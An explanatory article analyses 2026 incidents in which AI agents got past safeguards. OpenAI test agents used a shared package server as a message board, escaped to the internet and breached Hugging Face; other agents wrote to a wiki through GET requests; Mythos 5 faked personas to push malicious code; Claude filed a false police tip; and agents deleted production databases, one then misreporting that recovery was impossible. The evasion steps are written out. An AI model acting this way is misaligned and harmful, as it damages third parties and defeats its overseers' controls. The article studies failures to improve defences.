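OpenAI trains and tests its models in separate sandboxes, one for each run. Many tasks require software packages, which normally come from public websites. To avoid giving every sandbox internet access, the company ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. The server fetched packages from outside and passed them on to the sandboxes. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential, which OpenAI's technical report says was by design.

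The credential also let agents leave files on the server. The first known file dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the server fetch the documents, incidentally leaving a file there. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file that it needed. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

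Other agents found such notes from 13 May and added their own. The shared credential let them do this without breaking into anything. By 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server, and they shared the technique in their notes. On 26 June they used a different flaw to make themselves administrators. These agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack.

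After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw that had created the administrators. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC, about three hours after the earliest runs that outside investigators later examined. Removing the credential had closed one route between the agents, but every sandbox still used the same server, which let agents create folders without logging in. By that afternoon, they were exchanging messages in the folder names.

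METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. These 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model OpenAI had trained for persistence, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public model.

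On 10 July, one agent found 14 credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents used these and several flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find solutions online. According to METR, the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of meeting on the board, they had found a way to produce the answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

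### What had kept the agents apart

OpenAI meant to isolate most of its agents from one another, and their sandboxes did separate them, but the package server, Artifactory, did not. METR notes that Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so an agent that looked through its stored files could see what others had been fetching. Before the spring, as far as anyone knows, no agent had looked for others there or thought of leaving them a message. Their ignorance of one another was an accidental safeguard that protected the system only until one of them left a note. The agent that wrote the note of 12 May did not expect much from it. In its reasoning, it considered asking other agents for the file and added "but likely no".

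The number of agents made such a discovery much more likely. If each of *n* agents has a small, independent chance *p* of starting a message board, the chance that at least one does so is

P(at least one board) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one agent starts a board is then about 1 percent with 100 agents and about 86 percent with 20,000. If the sandboxes were unconnected, no other agent could read the note, but on a shared server all the others can find it. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, but it can't have been tiny, because in July two groups of agents set up boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

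Isolation had also kept the agents from persuading one another. One agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused because it reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also quotes agents that read the board, called the activity unethical and left, but they were a minority. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that more than 90 percent joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

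The flaws in the server existed before any agent found them, and at least one was in an old part of the login system that JFrog had kept. They did no harm while nobody knew about them. The server was inside OpenAI's research network and was meant to be used by programs downloading packages, so presumably few people had ever had both access to it and a reason to search it for weaknesses. Thousands of agents, trained to find vulnerabilities and short of other tools, then had both.

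OpenAI's engineers had considered that agents might attack their surroundings. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that one of them, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a public talk on the company's sandboxes on 1 July. He warned that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" by seizing full control of a machine, and he argued for running each sandbox in its own small virtual machine. That makes a sandbox much harder to break out of, but it does little to protect an outside service that every sandbox has permission to use.

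### Tasks that nobody could solve

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22 percent, in many attempts. Yet these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

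Many of these tasks are probably impossible. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be attacked through the vulnerability specified in the task. That share is larger than 22 percent, perhaps because OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct answer regardless of how the agent got it. The agent that started the main board spent seven hours on its server experiments and concluded that its task was impossible before it posted a request for ideas.

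OpenAI also compared agents by reasoning effort, meaning how much text a model may generate while working on a problem. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to find the message board and take part. Some had limits far above anything OpenAI sells to customers, because the company wanted to measure the most its models could do. METR found that many ran for several days.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of persistence. An agent that solves its task stops, so agents with unsolvable tasks had more time to come across the board by chance. A larger budget also gives even an aimless agent more opportunities to find it. To separate these effects, someone would have to give different models the same impossible tasks and the same budget, then compare how soon each one quits. OpenAI hasn't published such an experiment. Still, its figures are consistent with Anthropic's, where a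 limit on actions would have stopped several runs in time. OpenAI presumably set smaller budgets in its commercial products to limit computing costs, but those budgets may also be protecting other people's systems.

There is better evidence about where the persistence came from. OpenAI trained the research model partly to keep going, and some training tasks were broken because the company was running too many at once to keep every tool and connection working. Its reviews of the models' written reasoning show that agents learned to probe their surroundings, especially when the expected tools were missing or faulty.

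One task told an agent to publish a post on a test copy of a social media site and give it a specific update time. The page had no control for setting the time, so the agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed, and used this to change the time directly. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing how the original behaved. It found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Both agents received a reward. The rate of such probing rose during one of the training runs behind the research model.

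A broken tool would once have ended an agent's attempt, but in training agents practised getting around such obstacles, and the scoring favoured those that succeeded. The staff who built these tasks weren't trying to remove the old habit of stopping. Anthropic got a similar result when it released a version of Mythos 5 trained without the tasks that rewarded accepting that a task was impossible. OpenAI now says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and either stopping or asking for help, which would make the accidental safeguard deliberate.

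### The outage of 4 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and it stopped working. Incident responders received an alert the next day and, while trying to restore the service, found an administrator account that nobody at the company had authorised. They also found add-ons that let agents run their own commands on the server. By then the agents had held administrator powers for about nine days.

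The server's capacity limit accidentally served as an intruder alarm. It gave no protection during those nine days, but it eventually led people to inspect the machine.

OpenAI also had a designed alarm, which had already gone off. On 27 June, a security tool detected something on the research network scanning for services it could connect to. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Alderson, a blogger who writes about software and AI agents, observes that this control "worked perfectly" and the run carried on anyway. The staff were free to decide that the alert required no action, but it is hard to decide that about a server that has stopped responding.

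Even earlier, in late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and others on the internet when they shouldn't have been. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp that the board existed or why it mattered, so they treated the outage as a server compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, restricted the requests that agents could send and reported the flaw to JFrog. These repairs were sensible, but they didn't address why agents had been attacking the server or what the agents would do if they found another flaw.

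OpenAI says the rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect, so the next agents started without the old notes. However, the research model had been trained while the earlier board and internet route existed, and it set up a new board within about a day of the restart.

By 19 July, one storage area on the rebuilt server held about 20 million files and folders. METR's sample suggests that over 90 percent of them came from agents trying to cheat on security tasks. OpenAI's timeline lists no second outage, so anyone who had come to rely on outages as an accidental alarm for misuse would not have been alerted this time. It doesn't show whether the new server had more capacity or the agents used it differently.

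At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, interrupting the attack. They included all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but thinks an external process probably ended them before their budgets ran out. OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in, so this can't have been a response to it. The remaining agents continued and copied Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July, but activity on the board had fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked them out that day.

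Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried that its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its role only because agents had also begun attacking OpenAI itself. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server's accounts, and responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different internal model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. The key material gave the model privileges that nobody had granted to it or to the earlier agents.

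### An outlier, or a bad design

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That fairly describes a single run, since only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the main board. It is much less convincing as a description of the whole programme, because more than a fifth of the benchmark had never yielded a correct answer, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and message boards appeared in May, June and July. METR adds that agents from other companies have improvised such boards too.

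Several security specialists think the isolation was inadequate from the start. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI isolated its agents and then gave all of them access to one component with a network connection, a mistake the security field has known about for decades. He points out that designers of modern web browsers expect the sandbox to fail eventually and limit the damage in advance. Alderson writes that every security professional he knows would have rejected the design of OpenAI's system.

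Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack how OpenAI could have supplied packages more safely. An agent would ask a person or another agent for a package, who would place it somewhere the first agent could read but not write. Agents could not have used such a place to leave notes for one another or send requests to the internet. This would have been slower, and OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness given its understanding of the threat at the time. But the company has since removed Artifactory from this research environment, so the tests evidently depended on it less than the old design implied.

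The critics are right about the design. They wrote after the weak point had become obvious, but the principle they appeal to is old, and the late-May sighting gave OpenAI about six weeks to apply it. Still, calling the incident "not an AI story" goes too far. The same kind of server had supplied packages to earlier agents, apparently without any break-in, so the bad design alone can't explain why the trouble began in the spring of 2026. The agents had changed by then, and the newer ones kept working when their tools failed and searched the server for flaws that earlier agents had left alone.

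In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, faults OpenAI for assessing the model's risk only once, at the start of the test, although a long-running agent can acquire new abilities as it works. After each such change, someone should reassess what the agent can do and whether it should continue. For the package server, the obvious times to reassess were the first note in May and the administrator account in June. OpenAI now plans to test continuously whether its security guarantees still hold.

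Most of the evidence about what happened before July comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike, a paid adviser, helped validate key findings. METR took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI limited its review to the agents' conduct between 26 June and 13 July, and almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. It did not assess the safeguards or the company's response, which Alderson objects are exactly what an independent body should examine. METR had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so its counts are estimates.

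### Protections that customers had and the tests lacked

The agents in these tests worked without several protections that OpenAI gives its customers. The company had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do. It also used short, generic instructions instead of those in its coding agent, Codex, which tell a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

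After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness from Codex could reduce the rate to less than 1 percent of the rate with the generic instructions. In its public summary, the company reports a matching drop of more than a hundredfold but attributes it to the ChatGPT harness.

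This effect is large for a change that doesn't alter the model or its privileges. An organisation that replaces Codex with its own software, perhaps to save money or fit an existing system, could lose most of this protection without changing any permissions.

The figure is relative, and OpenAI has not published the baseline rate. The company also told METR that it had deactivated the research model and barred even its own researchers from using it, so the experiments probably used other models, which may have been easier to restrain. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't released the exact prompt from the original tests either. According to METR, the prompt clearly told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

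In a test of this size, a hundredfold reduction would also leave some attackers, seven instead of the 700 that attacked Hugging Face. The real number might be lower, because fewer agents would be recruiting others. But a single agent found the 14 credentials, and on a shared server the rest could read them within minutes.

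## Public websites that relied on human effort

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents usually had to find a password or a software flaw before they could harm another organisation. An agent needs neither to do harm on much of the public web, where anyone can edit a wiki, send the police a tip or propose a change to an open-source program. These services can be this open partly because misusing them is tedious. Most people who try to fill a wiki with rubbish soon get bored, because they have to write it all themselves.

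Open websites also depend on conventions that their software often doesn't enforce. Their owners expect that automated visitors will identify themselves and that opening a page won't change it.

### DSEwiki and its read-only visitors

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents started using DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, as a message board. The wiki was about 25 years old and almost dormant. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a summary on noze's company blog of the investigation that exposed the incident, reports that the wiki had earlier received about 20 edits in a decade. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) counts 13,400 posts by the agents in six weeks. At one minute per post, a person would have needed about 223 hours to write that many.

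The agents were working on a test of web research. They used the wiki to pass each other answers, share ways around their sandboxes, and leave instructions for later agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, stresses that their tasks were ordinary and harmless, so this behaviour can occur outside a hacking exercise.

OpenAI had tried to give them read-only access. A browser normally fetches a page with a GET request, and it usually submits a form with a POST request, which carries data for the website to store. The standard that defines these requests calls GET "safe", because it is meant only to retrieve something. Search engines rely on this when their programs follow millions of links. OpenAI therefore blocked its agents from sending POST requests, but the distinction is only "a convention, not a rule enforced anywhere", as TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*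 explains. On DSEwiki, an agent could get around the block like this:

1. The agent put its message into the address of a page, in the part after the question mark where a website would normally look for search terms.
2. It requested that address with GET, and OpenAI's filter let the request through.
3. The wiki's software looked for the text of an edit. The function it used, called param(), returns the text whether it arrived in an address or in a submitted form.
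4. The software saved the text as a new version of the page.

The developer Simon Willison identified the flaw on the day the investigation came out. The function belongs to a module that came with the Perl programming language until 2015, and DSEwiki runs on a variant of an old Perl program.

OpenAI designed its filter as a safeguard, but it worked only if every website the agents could reach followed the convention that GET requests don't change data. Most sites do, for their own reasons, and OpenAI had no control over the rest. The investigators consider wikis that accept edits by GET rare, but the agents could search the whole web and needed only one.

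A filter that blocks POST requests checks the type of request, but the website's code determines what the request does. An agent that reads from a stored copy of the web cannot change the original, and a list of approved sites at least lets someone test each site before the agent uses it. Blocking POST also does not stop an agent from sending information out, because every website receives whatever text the agent puts in the address.

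DSEwiki had presumably accepted edits by GET request for years without trouble because hardly anyone wanted to edit it. For the same reason, few people were watching it. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a human moderator cleaned up on 2 June, but the agents kept posting. They averaged about 320 posts a day, far more than a volunteer could keep deleting by hand.

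The public learned of this on 4 September, when the investigators published their findings and Reuters reported them. Fortune's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki* (2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only then and didn't say when it had learned of it. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents "wrote to several internet sites" in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour found during training and testing, and that it was working on one.

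Mowshowitz points out that visitors from OpenAI's network addresses opened the wiki just before the activity stopped, and concludes that the company knew before the Hugging Face intrusion. The visits make it likely that someone at OpenAI had found the message board, but they don't show how much that person understood or whom they told.

The investigators soon found traces of agents on 12 more websites. One investigator, Cormac Slade Byrd, told Fortune (2026) that the agents "tried many different approaches". In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own findings, summarised in *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026). Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community's editors approve, but OpenAI's agents tried to edit without disclosure or approval. Some of the attempted edits were meant to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching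 data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to use the foundation's public note-taking tool as a relay.

None of the article edits that Wikimedia describes were published, so Wikipedia fared better than DSEwiki. But the foundation says the agents may have contributed to disruptions of its sites, and that such traffic strains services with limited resources. When a charity plans its servers around human readers, the slow pace at which people read protects those servers by accident.

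### False identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and didn't try to make their web access read-only. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations.

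In the most serious sequence, between 25 and 28 July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet records.

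The maintainer refused the change. Another GitHub user had flagged the code as suspicious, and the agent denied any wrongdoing. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

AISI's own staff noticed the agent's activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had switched to Tor because GitHub restricts some network traffic. Within an hour, the staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. GitHub's restrictions led the agent to use a route that AISI was monitoring, though they didn't keep it out. Without the restrictions, the agent might have continued for longer, because AISI had no monitoring built to follow the exercise itself.

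Code review is a designed safeguard against bad code. Maintainers also had an accidental safeguard, because inventing several people and keeping their stories consistent takes a lot of work. When three strangers ask for the same change, a maintainer can usually assume that at least some of them are real people. An agent can invent all three in an afternoon, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence of support. The maintainer in this case judged the code and wasn't swayed by the apparent support for it.

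AISI had given earlier generations of models internet access, judging the risk acceptable. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. People online had therefore been relying on the good behaviour or limited ability of the models AISI tested.

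Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten bad runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models had no such incidents in 44. All the models had the same open connection. The comparison is imperfect because one bad run could make others more likely. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and reused.

The exercise was partly at fault, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside the permitted scope. But agents also went outside it in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI warns that it doesn't yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

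AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to these exercises. It will also require a reason each time before it grants internet access. It says that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

### A false tip to the police

In the third case, the agent needed almost no persistence. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Claude filled out a form there, indicating that it might have information about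 one of the killings.

Police forces keep tip forms simple so that nervous witnesses will use them. A phone check or a fee would keep out false tips and probably some true ones. The site could do without either largely because few people would spend time inventing a murder tip for no reason, and those who might would know that it was cruel and could get them into trouble. Claude didn't need a motive, because it had been told to perform a task on the page and filling in the form was probably the most obvious one.

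The tip was marked as spam, which presumably spared detectives from following it up but also gave them little reason to ask where it came from. They learned its origin from Anthropic on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said these cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

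Anthropic included the sensitive form in a wider disclosure on 9 October. In other cases Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It says the real-world impact was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

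Claude had also used link shorteners to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. A shortener replaces a long address with a short one that forwards to it, so a tool that checks only the address it receives may never check the final destination. OpenAI's filter had a similar flaw at DSEwiki, where it checked the type of request but not its effect.

### Phone checks, fees and rate limits

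Many websites have hurdles that impede misuse. In July, Anthropic described several that Mythos 5 met in the test where it published its Python package. To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It found no free phone number service, and its several attempts to get money for a paid one all failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number.

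An email provider typically asks for a phone number to stop people from registering accounts in bulk. For the provider, the check is a designed safeguard. For PyPI, it was an accidental one, since PyPI has no say in how email companies register their customers. The effort of getting an email address is the effort at the easiest provider:

effort = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where e₁ is the effort at the first provider, e₂ at the second, and so on. If 99 providers out of 100 add a phone check, the minimum doesn't change. In practice the 99 checks used to help anyway, because a person would try two or three providers and give up. An agent that keeps looking will get much closer to the true minimum.

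The hurdles in these cases had different purposes:

| Hurdle | Why it exists | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number for a new email account | To stop bulk registration | Mythos 5 found another provider |
| Price of a phone number | To earn the seller money | Mythos 5 couldn't pay |
| Token or fee for data | To identify or charge users | Claude worked around it |
| GitHub's network restrictions | Probably to limit abuse | Mythos 5 used Tor |
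| Approval for bots on Wikipedia | To keep automated edits under control | OpenAI's agents ignored it |
| Tedium of writing thousands of posts | No purpose | OpenAI's agents wrote 13,400 |

The hurdles designed against abuse did not clearly work better than the accidental ones, but they have owners who can strengthen them. An email company that finds agents getting past its phone check can change the check, whereas nobody is responsible for keeping wiki vandalism tedious.

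The price of a phone number was the only hurdle in the table that stopped an agent outright, though the agent then found a way around it. The price was a barrier because Mythos 5 had no money. An agent with a company credit card could have bought the number, and one with access to an employee's phone and mailbox could have passed the checks without trickery. An organisation that gives its agent a way to pay for travel therefore also removes a barrier at every website that relies on charging a small fee.

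Rate limits protect these sites less from agents than from spammers. The 13,400 posts on DSEwiki average one every four and a half minutes, so a limit of one post a minute would have interrupted the busier periods but allowed the same total. Spammers are often in a hurry, so a limit can make a site unprofitable for them, but an agent with nothing else to do can wait. A daily cap for the whole site would have worked better on a wiki that normally received two edits a year, although it would also have let the agents lock out everyone else by using it up.

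Requiring effort, such as registering an account or solving a CAPTCHA, deters misuse only if someone weighs the effort against the reward. No person did so in these cases, where the trouble came from agents whose operators wanted no harm. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to fill an old wiki with messages, and nobody at Anthropic had anything to gain from misleading the Philadelphia police. Effort never stopped determined criminals, who can pay people to register accounts or solve CAPTCHAs, but a site that faces such criminals should already have stronger protection.

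Checks on what an agent submitted generally worked better than checks on who submitted it. The maintainer on GitHub read the code and rejected it. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the harmful package, but only after real machines had run it. The spam label kept the false tip from looking like a real lead. These are only the cases that came to light, so they exclude any submissions that passed such checks unnoticed.

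Reading every submission also takes human effort. A maintainer who carefully reviews five proposed changes a week may have to skim if agents start sending fifty, and the agent in AISI's test needed only one approval.

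## Deleted production systems at PocketOS, Replit and Amazon

Agents have also damaged their own users' systems during routine commercial work. In three cases between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent deleted or disrupted part of a production system, the live system that people depend on. None of these agents had to exploit a software flaw, because each could use a credential or role that already allowed the damage.

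### A token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An entry on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, it came across a credential that didn't match. To fix this, it searched for a token that would let it delete a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

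Accounts differ on which credential the agent found. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key, which gives access to Amazon's cloud service. The founder and the hosting provider both describe a Railway token, and the command that each of them published goes to Railway's server, where an AWS key would not work.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the software. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and adds that the token gave access to everything in the account.

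Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited. Abdelwahab lists several kinds that work only in one workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Both may be partly right. Those narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, but Crane also wanted to limit what the holder can do there. A token restricted to PocketOS's production environment might still have let its holder delete the database, although Crane needed the token only to manage web addresses.

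### One request with no undo

The token's scope combined with two other weaknesses:

1. The token could delete storage as well as manage domains. Crane didn't know this, and says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.
2. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out deletions immediately. On the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, the same action needed a confirmation and took effect only after 48 hours.
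3. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, according to Crane, so the deletion took them too. The most recent backup that PocketOS could still use was three months old.

Changing any one of these would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the request. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even an hour's delay would have left time to cancel the deletion. With separate backups, PocketOS would still have gone offline, but it could have restored recent data. A rate limit on destructive commands, which Crane also complains Railway lacked, would not have helped, because the agent needed only one request.

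Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can easily type a name, so approval by message works better, as long as the agent can't read the owner's texts or email.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. It had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

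Railway says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. It also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, but doesn't say which copy it used to restore the data. If it used a disaster backup, a safeguard built for other kinds of data loss happened to protect PocketOS from an agent's deletion.

### What had kept people from the same mistake

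Railway's API had always worked this way. Deployment scripts used it, and a script does only what someone wrote in it. People mostly used the dashboard and other tools that Railway had designed to make accidental deletion hard. Railway designed the 48-hour delay as a safeguard, but it covered most human mistakes only because people preferred clicking a button to writing an API request. That preference was an accidental safeguard, and it didn't apply to an agent that could write the request in seconds.

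A person repairing a test system would also have had little reason to search unrelated files for a token, and might have hesitated to use one meant for something else. Because people behave this way, a token in a forgotten file is fairly safe on a machine that only its owner uses. An agent that searches every file removes that protection, even if its permissions stay the same. Nobody gave the PocketOS agent this token, whereas OpenAI had at least given its test agents their shared credential.

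Abdelwahab points out that people know production and staging are different even when the API treats them the same, and that someone who makes a mistake tends to stop and ask for help. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and Railway's reply came after the data was gone.

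PocketOS did have written rules for the agent. After the deletion, the agent quoted two rules. One told it never to guess, and it said it had broken that rule. The other told it never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. Git is software that tracks changes to code, so the literal wording of this rule didn't cover storage at a hosting company. Crane treats the deletion as a plain violation of both rules, which is fair given their purpose, and concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

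Human habits gave incomplete protection even before this. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, and quoted a warning in the API's documentation. Railway had documented the gap but closed it only after the PocketOS deletion, announcing on 1 May that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours as well (Railway, 2026).

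Railway also now delays deleting backups, and plans to make the scope of its tokens clearer. It encourages agents to connect through a separate service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent that can read a developer's files can still find an old token there and call the API directly, as the one at PocketOS did.

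### A freeze at Replit that nothing enforced

Replit lets people describe the software they want and has an agent write it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app there. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change the live system. SaaStr counts eleven all-caps warnings to the agent. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that the agent still ran "npm run db:push" without asking. In projects like this one, that command usually changes a database's structure to match the code.

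The freeze was a deliberate safeguard, but it consisted only of instructions in a chat. SaaStr says that Replit's design made a real freeze impossible to enforce. Announcing a freeze is often enough to stop human engineers. Lemkin recalled that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him was never to touch the production database, and people taught such a rule tend to be nervous about breaking it even when no software stops them.

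The agent could do this damage because the app had only one database. Lemkin's team had wrongly assumed that test data and live data were stored separately. A single database is convenient for a prototype, and while it contains only made-up records, a mistake does little harm. The lack of valuable data was an accidental safeguard. It disappeared when the team added real records, although the agent's privileges and the model stayed the same. Some Replit users had noticed the danger months earlier and set up a second database with an outside company.

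The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for what it considers a quickly built pet project, and notes that Lemkin didn't publish all his prompts. This is a reasonable objection to the more dramatic headlines, but it doesn't affect the explanation, because the same command would have been just as destructive to a database with a million customers.

Lemkin recovered the data using Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state. The agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback couldn't restore it, but he tried one anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described rollbacks as including database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have assumed the data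 was permanently lost.

### Separate databases, with exceptions

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that over the weekend Replit had started separating test and live databases automatically. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, in the first version of this separation, new apps began with an empty production database, the agent and the developer worked in a development database, and the developer had to move changes into production by hand.

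Replit says in its current documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes a new version. Replit first flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. An agent's bad decision can still damage live data, but only if the user approves the change.

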